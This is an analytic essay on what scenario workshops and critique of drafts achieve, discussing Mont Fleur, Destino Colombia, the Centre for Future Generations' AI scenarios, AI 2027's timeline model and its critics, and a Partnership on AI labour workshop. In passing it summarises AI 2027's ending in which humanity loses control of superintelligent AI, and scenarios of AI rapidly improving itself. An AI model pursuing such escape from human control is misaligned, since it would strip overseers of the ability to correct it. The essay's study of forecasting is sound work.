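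At the federal agency, 27 experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% of choices to 50% after the experts had seen several scenarios, while a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. This is the best evidence here that working with several futures changes what people recommend. But the experts could see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, so they could guess which answers were expected. The statistical tests also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the tests overstate how certain the result is.

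These experts also received finished scenarios, so the workshops tested whether using scenarios changes judgement. The workshops provide no evidence that helping to write scenarios improves judgement. An organiser who wants only the effect of using scenarios could save a lot of money by commissioning them and inviting people for one day.

### What organisers measured in 23 places

The broadest evidence on learning and relationships comes from *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015). The paper compared 23 exercises in 17 countries, from uplands in Scotland and England to coral reefs in Kenya. They mostly dealt with conservation, farming and natural resource management. A typical exercise took about a year and involved three workshops and around fifty people.

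The investigators who ran the exercises supplied the data by answering a 75-question survey about their own projects. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues, who found the cases by asking resilience researchers, say the sample may not be representative. In 21 of the 23 cases, members of the research team also facilitated the workshops. So the people who judged whether the exercises worked had mostly designed them, run them and published papers about them.

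These investigators reported social or mutual learning in 13 cases, new partnerships in 11, greater awareness of local problems in five, and a more cohesive community in four. Nine reported that the results were highly relevant to policy, because people had used the scenarios to discuss or guide ways of adapting to change.

Only eleven projects tracked their effects systematically, and just three of those kept tracking them after the project ended. Fifteen formally evaluated the exercise, mostly with interviews or surveys, and six of them did so mainly to find out what participants had learned. The usual reason for not monitoring or evaluating was a lack of time, staff or money. Only two cases, one in Indonesia and one in Papua New Guinea, have strong evidence of long-term effects, and the same two researchers contributed both.

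The figures on impact are also hard to reconcile. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues write that 20 of the 23 cases did not formally evaluate outcomes, which leaves three, yet they count five formally evaluated cases among the seven with strong evidence of an effect. They suggest that proper evaluation might have revealed deeper effects in other projects. It might also have shown that some of the reported learning didn't last.

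The review concludes that the method has enriched environmental management, but its discussion concedes that nobody can clearly substantiate broad claims about impact. The concession fits the evidence better than the conclusion does. The investigators' reports still have some value, since people who spend a year with a community notice things that a questionnaire would miss. These reports make it likely that participants learned something, but can't show that they learned more than they would have from an ordinary series of meetings.

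### Who was missing from the workshops

Eight of the investigators reported that powerful groups, including industry, large landowners and decision makers, were absent or poorly represented, and that this made the exercise less credible. Big resource companies were important actors in 14 of the places studied, even where they had no formal role in governance. Three investigators reported that people with little power, especially women, were absent. Two described cultural barriers that limited Indigenous people's participation.

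Each kind of absence undermines a different claim. If a mining company stays away, the participants may learn a lot from each other and still have no influence over the mine. If women stay away, the group may agree easily because it never heard the main objection. In both cases, an investigator could truthfully report "better relations among stakeholders".

Conflict broke out in seven exercises, mostly between participants with different views. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues list it among the challenges of the method, along with the cost of good facilitation. Conflict can also be a good sign, because it usually means people with opposed interests took part.

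### Mont Fleur

The most famous attempt to use scenarios among opponents took place in South Africa. In February 1990, the government released Nelson Mandela from prison and legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC) and the Communist Party. The first elections open to all races were held in April 1994. Between those dates, South Africans set up dozens of forums in which parties, unions, businesses and officials discussed housing, education, the economy and the constitution.

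In mid-1991 someone asked Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, to organise another conference on South Africa's economic future. He decided to try scenarios instead. After consulting members of the ANC and PAC, he and the political scientist Vincent Maphai assembled 22 politicians, academics, trade unionists and business people, who took part as individuals rather than delegates. Adam Kahane of Shell facilitated, and a German foundation and a Swiss development agency funded the project.

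Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) reprints the group's report with a later introduction by Kahane. The group held three-day workshops in September and November 1991 and March 1992 at a conference centre outside Cape Town. Members first proposed 30 stories, including revolution, right-wing revolt and a free-market utopia. Nobody could make a plausible story of the Chinese Red Army helping to liberate the country, so they dropped it. After testing the stories for plausibility and consistency, the group kept nine, then reduced these to four.

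The final set of scenarios depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the negotiations produce a settlement, whether the transition is quick and decisive, and whether the new government's policies are sustainable. Each question arises only if the answer to the previous one is yes, so there are four endings rather than eight.

| Scenario | What happens | Whose hopes it challenged |
|---|---|---|
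| Ostrich | Talks fail and the government forms an alliance with moderates. Resistance and repression follow, and the parties return to the table in a worse position. | People in government and business who wanted a deal with their allies instead of their opponents |
| Lame Duck | A settlement creates a long transition under a coalition with minority vetoes. The government can't act, and investors wait. | Those who wanted tight limits on majority rule |
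| Icarus | A new government takes over quickly, spends more than the country can sustain, and the economy collapses. | People on the left who expected public money to end poverty quickly |
| Flight of the Flamingos | A quick transition and sustainable policies lead to democracy and widely shared growth. | Those who thought a good outcome was impossible |

The group spread the scenarios unusually well. It published a 14-page newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video of cartoons and presentations by members, and held discussions with more than fifty organisations, including the national executives of the ANC and PAC, the governing National Party, government departments and large companies. A preacher urged his congregation to be Flamingos, and a caller to a rural radio station worried about Lame Duck. After hearing about the scenarios, President F. W. de Klerk reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich."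 The team disbanded at the end of 1992.

Kahane describes the participants as coming from across the ideological spectrum, but the original report calls the team a "left-of-center group". Both descriptions have some basis, since the members included Johann Liebenberg of the Chamber of Mines as well as future ANC ministers. The Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in the negotiations, did not take part, and Kahane says its absence diminished the project.

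Kahane also claims that a scenario conversation is about facts and logic, with no place at its core for values. This is hard to accept when three of the scenarios end badly and the fourth is pictured as a flock of birds taking off together. The scenarios amount to a fairly clear argument for a prompt settlement and cautious spending. That may have been good advice, and it carried more authority because left-wing economists had helped to write it.

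### Did flamingos change economic policy?

The largest claims for Mont Fleur concern economic policy. In 1996 the ANC-led government adopted the Growth, Employment and Redistribution programme (GEAR), which was far more cautious about public spending than many of the party's supporters had expected. Reos Partners, a consultancy that Kahane co-founded, traces this change to the workshops. It quotes Trevor Manuel, a participant who became finance minister, as saying in 2000 that the path to GEAR was "not a straight line" but that a fair amount of it went back to Mont Fleur. Maphai said that Manuel and Tito Mboweni, another participant and later governor of the central bank, were determined to prevent Icarus.

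Manuel's testimony deserves weight because he took part in the workshops, then helped to make the policy, and said he could still recite the scenarios. But he was recalling events from eight years earlier, after his policy had become the government's, and a finance minister might like to say that opponents had reasoned their way to it together. Nobody seems to have recorded what he thought about public spending before September 1991, so it is hard to tell whether the workshops changed his mind or gave him a good way to express what he already thought.

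Other people were sending similar messages. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes how Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, led a team whose "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios drew an enormous public response in 1986. The large financial companies Nedcor, Old Mutual and Sanlam sponsored scenarios in the early 1990s. The future ministers also faced lenders, investors and a declining economy. Any of these influences could have made the future ministers cautious.

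A scenario can resemble what happened without having caused any of it, but some later writers treat a scenario's coming true as a sign of success. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, describes Flight of the Flamingos as a fairly accurate forecast of the prudence and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years. The four scenarios covered such different outcomes that one was likely to look accurate afterwards.

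The constitutional settlement is a more awkward test of Mont Fleur's influence. The Lame Duck scenario was a warning against a long coalition with sunset clauses, which phase out parts of the old system gradually. The parties later agreed on a coalition government for up to five years, and the ANC accepted sunset clauses for civil servants, but the National Party did not get the cabinet veto it wanted. These facts fit both an admirer's view that the negotiators heeded the warning and stopped short of a Lame Duck and a sceptic's view that they ignored it.

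Kahane himself writes, more modestly, that Mont Fleur contributed to a common vocabulary alongside the other forums but didn't resolve the crisis. He also says that the informal connections between participants were standard in that period. If so, the nine days together may have mattered more than the scenarios. Opponents who spent those nine days discussing housing might have built equally good relations.

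### Destino Colombia

In 1997, Kahane helped run a similar exercise in Colombia called Destino Colombia. About forty people took part, including politicians, business people, trade unionists, academics and figures close to the armed groups. Guerrillas from the FARC and the ELN joined by telephone, whereas Mont Fleur had lacked even one of the main political parties.

Its four scenarios described a country that lets its problems drift, one that negotiates peace with the guerrillas, one that restores order by force, and one in which citizens rebuild cooperation from below. The organisers published them widely, but the war went on. Peace talks with the FARC collapsed in 2002, and voters then elected Álvaro Uribe, who pursued a military campaign much like the third scenario. The government and the FARC signed a peace agreement only in 2016, under President Juan Manuel Santos, who had helped to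 launch Destino Colombia almost twenty years earlier. Other armed groups kept fighting after the agreement.

We can't conclude that scenarios worked in South Africa and failed in Colombia, because the two countries differed in too many other ways. South Africa's main parties were already negotiating, and foreign governments strongly favoured a settlement, so the country might have reached the same one without Mont Fleur. Colombia's armed groups had income from drugs and kidnapping, and good reasons to doubt that the state would protect them if they disarmed. The violence there might have been worse without Destino Colombia, or it might have been the same.

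An admirer can credit the 2016 agreement to the exercise, given Santos's role in both, but if an effect may take twenty years to appear, no amount of continued violence could count as evidence against the method. Kahane's advice on timing also makes the method hard to evaluate. He says that such projects depend above all on whether leaders are ready to talk about the future together. This is sensible advice for an organiser, but leaders who are ready to talk are also more likely to settle without any scenarios, so projects that follow it will tend to look successful whether or not they achieve anything.

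### From a workshop to a revised plan

Written plans are easier to study than peace settlements, because a researcher can compare the text before and after a workshop. Burkina Faso and Ghana used the West African scenarios to review national policies, which at least shows that officials found them usable. But a revised paragraph is weak evidence of a changed decision, because ministries revise draft plans anyway and can add a sentence about uncertainty without reallocating any money. Stronger evidence would be a budget line or legal clause that officials changed for a reason they first heard in the workshop.

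Officials might leave scenarios unused for ordinary reasons. In a third of the cases that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues reviewed, decision makers and other powerful people were missing or poorly represented, so somebody had to persuade them afterwards. Officials who did attend may have been too sure of their views to change them, as the most confident transport experts were. Research teams also tend to leave when their funding ends, often before the next plan or budget is decided. By then the official who attended may have moved to another post.

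The transport workshops avoided part of this problem by starting from a list of investments that an agency was already considering. Participants knew which decision they were advising on and that the agency would read their answers. A government using AI scenarios could do the same with, say, twelve proposed measures on model testing, computing power and retraining. It would then have a record of which measures participants favoured before and after the workshop, even if they later forgot the scenarios.

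### A study that would settle more

A better study would start with many similar decisions. Suppose 200 local authorities are each about to revise a plan for using AI in public services. Researchers choose half at random to hold a one-day scenario workshop. The others spend a day discussing the same evidence with the same mix of people and equally good facilitators, but without scenarios. If only the workshop group got a day of discussion, the researchers couldn't tell whether the scenarios or the discussion itself had made the difference.

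Before either meeting, every participant would privately record which measures they think the plan should contain, how sure they are, and some forecasts that can be checked within two years as a test of their judgement. They would also describe the position of someone they disagree with, and that person would say whether the description is fair, which tests whether opponents understand each other. Participants would repeat all this straight after the meeting and again six months later, to see whether any effect on judgement or understanding lasts.

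To measure effects on policy, assessors who don't know which authorities held scenario workshops would compare each authority's old and new plans, and check two years later what it had paid for. The study would need a large but not unreasonable number of plans. If 30% of plans change substantially after an ordinary meeting and 50% after a scenario workshop, a standard calculation gives about 93 plans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

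Researchers can't randomise large numbers of peace processes, and few governments are writing national policy on frontier AI. For single cases like these, the best available method is to collect dated evidence as events unfold, including private statements, drafts and minutes, and to look for arguments that appear only after the workshop. This could rule out some explanations for a decision, though it wouldn't prove what caused it. If someone had asked Manuel and Mboweni in August 1991 to write down how much a new government could safely spend, we could judge Mont Fleur's effect on economic policy much more easily.

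## What does criticism of a draft change?

Drafting teams can keep their early versions, so it should be easier to trace how criticism changed a scenario than how a scenario changed a minister's mind. Critics can point out a factual error, such as a wrong figure for a country's chip production, or an inconsistency, such as a company that keeps a model secret and sells it in the same year. They can also point out that the draft leaves out an entire possible future, or ignores people with a stake in the outcome, such as workers who would lose their jobs. How drafters invite criticism strongly affects which of these faults they hear about.

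| Form of critique | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private comments on a draft | Factual errors, implausible passages | Faults in parts that few readers open |
| Structured rounds with chosen experts | Missing futures in the experts' own fields | Interests that no expert shares |
| Open comment | Factual errors | Faults that take days of work to find |
| Published dissent | Inconsistencies and bad reasoning | Little, but it usually comes after publication |
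| Rival scenarios | Missing futures, and missing interests if the people affected write them | Errors in the original |
| Bets | Overconfident forecasts | Anything without a date and a judge |

Organisers usually combine several of these but still miss some faults. For example, the objection about exchange rates reached the IPCC only after its formal review. Missing interests are the hardest to find because the people who would notice them are usually absent. Experts sometimes raise those interests for them, as GO-Science's reviewers did when they objected to its treatment of jobs.

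### The arms race gains a second ending

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells each one year by year and gives it two endings. In "The Plateau", progress stalls. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", a serious accident leads to an agreement between the United States and China. The other two are "Takeoff", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and "Arms Race".

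The Centre for Future Generations borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see each other's views between rounds. It invited people from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to keep the work independent of commercial interests. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and joined structured feedback sessions in November. The Centre asked all of them about plausibility, gaps and missing actors, and asked specialists about their own fields, such as biological weapons or AI development in China. Some who couldn't attend sent comments or joined calls between January and April 2025.

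The largest change was to Arms Race. The first draft assumed that state-backed competition would end in acute conflict. Some feedback described a different outcome, in which rival powers act cautiously and the world stays divided for a long time without war. The Centre kept both outcomes as endings. In "Hot War", the United States rejects a Chinese proposal for a pause on military AI because nobody could verify it, and a month later Chinese troops land on Taiwan. In "Multipolar World", the blocs settle into a fragile and mistrustful balance.

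In this case, critics added a future that the draft lacked, which changes how users would prepare. A European government needs to stockpile chips if it expects a war over Taiwan, but it needs its own suppliers if it expects twenty years of rivalry.

In response to comments, the Centre also wrote more about effects on major economies. Later it changed an ending of Takeoff because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released competitive open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Centre says it had no structured outside feedback on that revision.

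The reviewers' expertise probably influenced which gap they found. The Centre had looked for people who knew about AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks, and they found a gap in the geopolitics. None of the named reviewers comes from a trade union. Job loss was among the 25 factors the Centre first considered, but the Centre dropped it from the core list because it judged that job loss mostly follows from how autonomous AI systems become.

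All this comes from the Centre's own account, which describes changes the Centre accepted but none that it refused. The Centre counts 20 experts but names only 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. It also thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, for contributing several experts but lists nobody from there, which may explain the two missing names.

### Four rules and 210 futures

The Centre built its scenarios by morphological analysis, with nine factors that are each either true or false:

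- AI agents can do ordinary office tasks reliably.
- AI makes AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A method exists for aligning AI systems too capable for humans to check.
- The United States has only a narrow lead over China.
- One developer is a clear front-runner.
- Powerful open-weight models are available.
- The two governments are racing each other with large state projects.
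- A multilateral agreement restricts the most advanced AI.

Nine such factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre lists four that it ruled out:

1. AI research is not automated, and no alignment method exists.
2. There is a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, but no multilateral agreement.
3. Powerful open-weight models are available, and guardrails fail.
4. The two governments are racing, but AI research is not automated.

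The first and last rules both concern automated research. They allow four combinations of the alignment and racing factors if research is automated and only one if it isn't, which makes five combinations in all. The second rule allows seven of the eight combinations of its three factors, and the third allows three of four. No rule restricts the factor for office agents, so it doubles the total. That gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 futures, which the Centre then grouped into ten narratives by discussion.

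The Centre deserves credit for publishing its rules, which GO-Science did not do, but two of its definitions contradict each other. Its table of factors defines a narrow American lead as *less* than one year over China, while its explanation of the second rule defines the same factor as a lead of *at least* one year. An American company 18 months ahead of everyone would have a narrow lead only under the second definition.

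The first definition is probably the intended one. An American developer that is a year ahead of everyone can't also be less than a year ahead of China, so ruling out the pair makes sense. Under the second definition, the rule would exclude every future in which an American company is clearly ahead and no multilateral agreement exists, even though such a future is consistent.

The third rule has a similar problem. The Centre explains that it left out futures with powerful open models and *no* large-scale misuse, but the pair it lists has guardrails failing, which is closer to the opposite. Reversing the pair still leaves 210 futures, but 70 of them are different ones. The explanation is also revealing. The Centre calls the combination of open models and little misuse plausible, and says it left it out because misuse is more relevant to policy. The Centre thus removed on purpose most of the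 open and safe futures that GO-Science's sets also lack. (One ending of The Plateau, "A Bright Winter", is fairly open and fairly safe, but its AI is less capable.)

The first rule is even stranger if read literally, because it removes futures in which research is not automated and alignment is unsolved, and those sound a lot like The Plateau. The Centre probably meant that alignment matters less when research is not automated, so it didn't need to consider those futures both with alignment solved and with it unsolved.

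These slips may have done little harm, because the Centre chose its final narratives by discussion and then revised them. But reviewers can catch such inconsistencies if someone asks them to. The Centre describes asking its experts about the scenarios but doesn't mention asking them about the exclusion rules. One careful reader with the table of definitions and the four rules would probably have found the contradiction in an afternoon.

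### AI 2027 and its readers

Far more people read drafts of AI 2027, which was published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which an American company automates AI research during 2027 and soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In one ending humanity loses control and dies, and in the other a slowdown prevents this. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style, according to the project's *About Us* page.

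The project ran tabletop exercises before and during the writing. Its own counts range from "more than a dozen" exercises to about 25, and from about a hundred people commenting on the text to hundreds reviewing it. It names nearly eighty of these people, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of rapid progress. Kokotajlo reports that Marcus liked the draft.

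In the version of the exercise that the project offers to outside groups, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting from April 2027 in the story, when an American company has already built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Players can discover that a government would react differently from how the authors imagined. But they can't object to the starting point, so the fact that most games end in superintelligence is weak evidence for the scenario.

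Steve Newman's case shows another limit of private comment. He is listed as a reader of the draft, and after publication he argued that the story breaks Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. The project estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and roughly a year with it, a speed-up that Newman put at 250 times. If even 1% of the work can't go faster, the whole can speed up by at most a factor of 100. The project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, another reader of the draft. He argued that AI systems better than the best researchers would leave no human-only tasks to slow things down, so the question is whether a shortage of computing power would. This exchange usefully narrowed the dispute in public, where other people could follow it.

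### Forty-five months from any starting point

The most damaging criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, and it concerned the model behind the dates, not the story. The model uses "time horizons", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability the authors put this at 15 minutes in early 2025. They gave about 40% probability to a curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

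4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never reaches 45 months, however large *n* becomes. The curve therefore goes to infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon is, as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

Lifland required a horizon of ten years of work for a superhuman coder. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, reaching that takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on this curve, before counting any help from AI in speeding up research. Suppose instead that AI systems could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work in 2025, which is effectively no work. They would need 36 more doublings, which would add only eight months on this curve but over 13 years with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

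Another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised this point earlier, joking that even a sloth with an abacus would reach general AI within a few years. The project replied that the curve was a quick approximation meant only for recent AI systems, and that a second method, less affected by the problem, had influenced the authors more. That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the authors gave the 10% figure no range of uncertainty, even though titotal found that it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland added a range in a later version.

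The authors also withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, which would tilt the trend upward. titotal showed that faster release points the other way. If older models waited seven months for release and new ones wait one, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the shorter wait. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* still rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the faults made the model "bad".

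Many readers missed the problems titotal found in the timelines model. The authors say they sent the timelines write-up to everyone who got a late draft of the story, but almost nobody looked at it. They also asked a few forecasters to review it, but mainly to estimate its parameters. *The practical value of flawed models* says its writer had opened the code and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to turn it off, but still missed most of what titotal found. A long list of readers doesn't show which parts they read, so convenors who publish one should say who checked which part.

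Open comment is better at small corrections. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check of the story's predictions for August 2025, found them late by weeks rather than months. A commenter then noticed that the post had used the wrong version of a benchmark, and the author corrected it.

### Rival stories and wagers

The AI Futures Project offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. This is a sensible scheme and more than most organisations do. It doesn't mention a reward for pointing out whose interests a draft leaves out, perhaps because a team trying to predict the future has less reason to look for such omissions.

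In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, went through the scenario month by month. He mostly agreed about the danger but expected several companies to stay nearly level, China to be stronger and events to be much more chaotic. For the later months, he largely wrote his own scenario. He also observed that a story made only of the most plausible next steps will run too smoothly, because real years contain unlikely events.

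Another reader, Yitzi, wrote a full alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. In a blog post with the same title as its scenario, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. As an illustration, it gave each of three such shocks a 30% chance. Each is unlikely, so each stays out of the story, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Comments on a single storyline can't fix this, because only more stories can represent the missing futures.

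The project has also made bets. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that, as of April 2028, AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure, a level of confidence that a comment on a draft would not have revealed.

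Most of the bets on offer were about whether an intelligence explosion would come in 2027 or 2028, and the project team soon wanted different ones. Bets also need a forecast to bet against. The Centre decided not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, so a sceptic can call Hot War far-fetched but has no stated probability to challenge.

### The authors grade themselves

Events can also show that forecasters were wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the story. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure, even though they were grading their own predictions. They also admitted that they had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, which affects the grade.

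If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff further. By August 2026 they expected it slightly sooner again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The grading covers only the first nine months of the story, the least disputed part.

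The date in the title was closer to the authors' single most likely year, though many readers took it as their central estimate. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the story as it was because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time and changed few of its implications. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later complained of substantial errors in press reports about their views.

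### Does wide comment make a forecast shared?

AI 2027 probably had more critics than any other AI scenario, and their criticism improved it. It still isn't a shared scenario the way the climate pathways are. Four people decided what went into it, and its two endings branch from the same events in 2027, so neither suits a ministry that expects slower progress.

A forecast has to state what its writers believe, so this isn't a failure on their part. If Kokotajlo had moved the takeoff to 2045 to satisfy the sceptics, the text would no longer have been his forecast, and nobody could have graded it fairly. A group writing a shared set of scenarios, by contrast, has to include futures that some of its members find unlikely. Asking a hundred people to comment on one forecast doesn't add those futures, however carefully its writers listen.

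After publication, a climate researcher suggested putting experts' commentaries alongside such a scenario, so that less informed readers could see the main disagreements. Kokotajlo said the project might try a version of this. It would take little work and help readers more than a list of names does.

Lifland had earlier helped run a workshop that gave participants much more control. Each person wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then reviewed, discussed and revised the scenarios in groups of three. The organisers gave them a question to discuss: if you saw this person's scenario come true up to a certain stage, when would you expect superintelligence? Suppose Ann expects it in 2045 and Bob in 2030. If Ann would say 2031 after seeing Bob's first two stages come true, they agree about what follows and disagree only about whether those stages will happen.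 If she would still say 2045, they disagree about how AI progress works.

Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, though they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Six agreed to share their scenarios, three of them anonymously. Everyone both wrote and critiqued scenarios, but nobody tried to turn the results into a common set. A convenor could reuse the question about stages and add that step.

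### The same people on several lists

The published names show that the people who write AI scenarios also review each other's.

| Person | AI 2027 | Centre for Future Generations | OECD scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland | Authors | Reviewers | |
| Daan Juijn | Reviewer | Author | |
| Zershaaneh Qureshi | Reviewer | Reviewer | |
| Dexter Docherty, Hamish Hobbs | | Reviewers | Authors |

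Many of the contacts were less formal. The Centre's team met regularly with researchers from other civil society organisations in the AI Scenarios Network, a study group, to criticise each other's drafts. Convergence Analysis, a research group that contributed several of the Centre's reviewers, founded the network. Few people have thought hard about these questions, so some overlap is unavoidable, and experienced scenario writers make good critics.

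Criticism of drafts also makes agreement between the sets weak confirmation. In AI 2027, China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027, and in the Centre's Arms Race, it steals models from the leading American company in the first half of that year. The two teams may have reached the same conclusion independently, but the idea could equally have passed from one to the other in a comment on a draft. The published accounts don't show which happened. The Centre also used AI 2027's estimates of available computing power as an upper bound for most of its own, so similar curves in the two publications are hardly surprising.

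Climate modelers had the same problem. For AI, the disagreements that remain after all this contact are more informative. Kokotajlo and Lifland both advised the Centre, and it still published a scenario in which progress stalls.

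## What have stakeholder workshops on AI futures produced?

On 29 and 30 July 2026, the Partnership on AI held a workshop in Washington with the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economics of AI. The organisers wanted to know which measures governments, companies and unions should start on in 2026, however fast AI advances. Participants included people from trade unions and people with direct ties to the AI industry. The Centre for Future Generations had excluded anyone with such ties, and none of the reviewers it named came from a trade union.

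### Who came to Washington

According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people took part. About a third came from industry, including frontier developers. Most of the rest came from unions and civil society groups, with several guests from multilateral and development institutions.

The participants included a steering committee that had been advising the project since the spring. Partnership on AI lists 19 committee members, four of whom work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Three come from labour bodies: UNI Global Union, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the National Education Association, an American teachers' union. The others include the economists Anton Korinek and Dani Rodrik, officials from the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme, and directors at two African research organisations.

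The committee has an unusually good mix of knowledge and interests, but it has gaps. Apart from a lawyer at a large firm, it has nobody from a company that mainly buys AI, such as a bank, a retailer or a call-centre operator, even though those companies will decide how many people to dismiss. It also has no national ministry or legislator, although Congress would have to pass several of the measures the workshop discussed. The National Association of Counties is the nearest thing to an American public authority on the list.

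### What participants were given

Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes two scenarios for 2030 that the workshop organisers supplied. In "Slow", AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly, and it mostly affects knowledge work. More people work fewer hours than they want, or on contracts with unsteady pay. Headline unemployment barely moves, so nothing prompts governments to act. In "Fast", AI and robots both improve faster than they do now. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to asset owners before tax and welfare systems can adapt.

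Participants also received a starter list of recommendations on taxation, public investment, worker power and international coordination. The Partnership on AI had drawn it up from its own 2023 guidelines and from discussions with the committee. Small groups, in one track on the United States and another on the rest of the world, refined the list, added to it, and voted for the proposals they found most promising.

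The organisers said that neither scenario was a prediction, but participants still argued about how likely each one was. When people are given only two futures, they probably find it hard not to ask which one they are heading for.

The two scenarios also leave out many other possible futures. The Partnership on AI names three factors that determine how AI affects jobs: the pace of technical progress, how quickly industries adopt the technology, and public policy. If each could go one of two ways, there would be eight combinations, including "Slow" and "Fast". One missing combination has rapid technical progress but slow adoption, which is roughly what GO-Science describes in "Augmented Growth". A union official might find that future the most interesting, because law and bargaining could slow adoption.

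### What gained support

| | United States track | Global track |
|---|---|---|
| More support | Capital gains and corporate taxes on wealth generated by AI | Open-source models trained on local data and in local languages |
| | Wider collective bargaining | Impact assessments and worker protections in public procurement |
| | Public services that don't depend on having a job, built out from Medicare and Social Security | A say for workers in how AI is developed and deployed |
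| | Unemployment insurance that covers more people and pays more | Global data on how AI affects labour |
| | Far more training through community colleges and apprenticeships | |
| Resistance | Government ownership stakes in leading AI companies | Pausing AI agents already in use to review their effects |
| Role of training | A priority in both scenarios | Mostly relevant in "Slow" |

The Partnership on AI calls these results a snapshot of where support began to build, and plans further consultation before it recommends anything. That caution is justified, partly because a proposal could have won a clear majority without any votes from industry. If the 46 participants split evenly, each track had 23 people, about eight of them from industry, which leaves 15 votes from other sectors. Only a breakdown of votes by sector could show whether AI companies supported wider collective bargaining or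 whether its support came only from unions and civil society groups. The Chatham House Rule rightly stops the organisers from saying who argued for what, but it need not stop them from publishing totals for groups of eight or more.

Voting for the most promising proposals also doesn't test whether they are robust. For that, each group would have to rate every measure twice, once for each scenario. Training, for example, counts as robust only in the American track, which generally wanted it in both futures. The global track leaned towards public investment and social protection in "Fast", presumably because training is little use to someone whose next job is disappearing too.

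Participants disagreed about what open-source models mean for access, sovereignty and safety, and about how their recommendations should change if a few providers dominate the market or if it stays competitive. Comparing slow and fast progress can't resolve this, because the value of open models depends on how capable and safe they are, which neither scenario varied. The global track would have needed one future in which open models keep up with the best closed ones, and another in which they fall behind or prove dangerous.

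### Triggers that might never fire

Some groups proposed trigger points, such as a set level of some indicator at which unemployment insurance would automatically expand. Others replied that governments have only ever created such policies after a crisis forced them to.

A triggered policy is possible, though the sceptics have a point about when such laws get passed. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high enough. Congress has still had to pass emergency programmes in bad recessions, which suggests that the automatic extensions were too small.

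Choosing the indicator looks like the harder problem. Suppose a rule expands benefits when unemployment passes 6%. In "Fast", the rule works, though perhaps late. In "Slow", people lose hours and security instead of whole jobs, unemployment stays at 4.5%, and the rule never takes effect. The organisers wrote this difficulty into "Slow" by defining it as a scenario with no alarming headline figure.

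Layoffs that employers blame on AI would be a worse indicator. American employers cited AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. But the Partnership on AI notes a dispute over how many of these cuts were made to correct earlier overhiring, with AI as a respectable excuse. If blaming AI cost employers money or triggered a new tax, they would probably find another excuse.

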